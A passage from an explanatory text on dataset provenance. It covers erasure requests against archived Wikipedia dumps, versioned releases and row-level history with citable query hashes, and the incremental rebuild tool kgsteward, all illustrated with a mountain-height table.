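A permanent copy protects a dataset from losses at the source, but some of those losses are deliberate. Administrators delete pages that defame people or reveal private details, but dumps made before the deletion still contain them. Wikimedia's *License information* warns that dumps may also include copyright infringements that nobody has noticed yet. Wikimedia can later remove the infringing text from its site, but not from copies other people have already downloaded.

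In the European Union, people can sometimes require an organisation to erase data about them. The law makes an exception for scientific research and archives in the public interest, where erasure would make the work impossible or seriously harm it. It is debatable how far this exception covers a public dataset that anyone can download. ReGKG-2025, for instance, keeps the names of people in the news, and some of its records include quotations.

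Releasing pointers instead of text protects people who delete their posts, because a dataset that contains only a post's identifier no longer leads to the text once the post is deleted. This also makes it harder to rebuild the full dataset. No format completely satisfies both archivists, who want the text preserved, and privacy advocates, who want deletions respected.

Suppose the researcher had added a column for the first person to climb each mountain, and one climber asked for their name to be removed. If the researcher only deleted the name from the table, the next rebuild from the archived dump would put it back. The researcher would also have to add a rule to the build program that leaves the field empty for that mountain. The rule can identify the mountain by its page number, so it doesn't have to contain the climber's name.

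The researcher would then publish the corrected table as a new version and withdraw the old one. A notice in its place could give the old version's number, the date and a general reason. Outsiders could no longer check the old table's hash, since nobody could legitimately give them the file. If the researcher had published a separate hash for each row, outsiders could still check the other three rows. The archived dump is harder to deal with, and restricting access to it may be the most reasonable compromise.

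### Staying current without losing the past

Many users want the latest data, but someone checking an old result needs the data that produced it. Numbered releases are the simplest way to serve both. The researcher could publish version 1.0 from the March dump and version 1.1 from the June dump, each with its own manifest and archived inputs, and never change a published release. This works well for a dataset that changes a few times a year, but storing a new copy for every edit would soon take up a lot of space.

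For databases that change all the time, a working group of the Research Data Alliance, an international organisation for data sharing, published 14 recommendations in 2015. They replace copies with a history of each row. When a value changes, the database keeps the old one and records when it stopped being current:

| Mountain | Height | Valid from | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Tavin | 3,120 m | 1 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 |
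| Mount Tavin | 3,112 m | 15 June 2026 | Now |

The dates are when the researcher updated the table, not when an editor changed Wikipedia. Suppose a geographer asks the database on 2 April for all mountains above 2,850 metres and gets Mount Orrel and Mount Tavin. The database sorts the rows in a fixed order, stores the query, the time and a hash of the result, and gives the geographer a permanent identifier to cite. When a reader follows the identifier years later, the database reruns the query on the rows that were valid on 2 April. If the new hash matches the stored one, the reader has exactly the data that the geographer used. A row count wouldn't be enough, because the query returns two mountains both before and after the correction.

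The method takes little space and lets people cite exactly the part they used. But someone has to run the database indefinitely, so the recommendations cover moving it to new software. The method also preserves only the dataset's own history, so a stranger would still need the March dump to rebuild the 3,120 from Wikipedia.

FactNet's planned update packages would need a similar system, because a user who missed one would have a copy that matches no official version. The makers could prevent confusion by numbering the packages, publishing the hashes a correct copy should have after each one, and issuing a full release now and then. They would also have to save the edits they used, because Wikimedia's public stream of edits goes back only days or weeks.

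Some tools already update only what has changed. *kgsteward* (Pagni, Engler and colleagues, 2026) is a program for research groups that combine their own results with public databases, such as the protein database UniProt, which has a new release every two months. The user writes a configuration file that lists each part of the combined database, its source and the other parts it depends on. At every run, kgsteward hashes each part's inputs and rules and compares the result with the hash from the last run. It rebuilds the parts whose hashes have changed, and then everything that depends on them.

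For the mountain table, the parts could be the English heights, the German heights and a combined table. If the researcher corrected the German mapping, kgsteward would rebuild the German heights and the combined table but leave the English heights alone. The program sometimes rebuilds more than necessary. For example, adding a comment to a script changes the hash, so the program rebuilds that part and everything that depends on it, even though the data stay the same. Pagni and colleagues considered comparing the rebuilt data instead, but that would take too long for large databases.

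Kgsteward checks remote files less thoroughly, because downloading them just to compute a hash could take hours. It checks only the address, size and modification date that the server reports. If someone corrected Mount Tavin's height from 3120 to 3112 in a remote file, the size would stay the same, and kgsteward would miss the correction if the server reported the wrong date. Users can reduce this risk by configuring kgsteward to check another file as well, such as a published list of hashes.

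The configuration file is easy to keep under version control, but it doesn't contain the remote data. If someone runs last year's file today, kgsteward will load whatever is now at each address. To rebuild last year's database, they need addresses that lead to fixed releases or archived copies.
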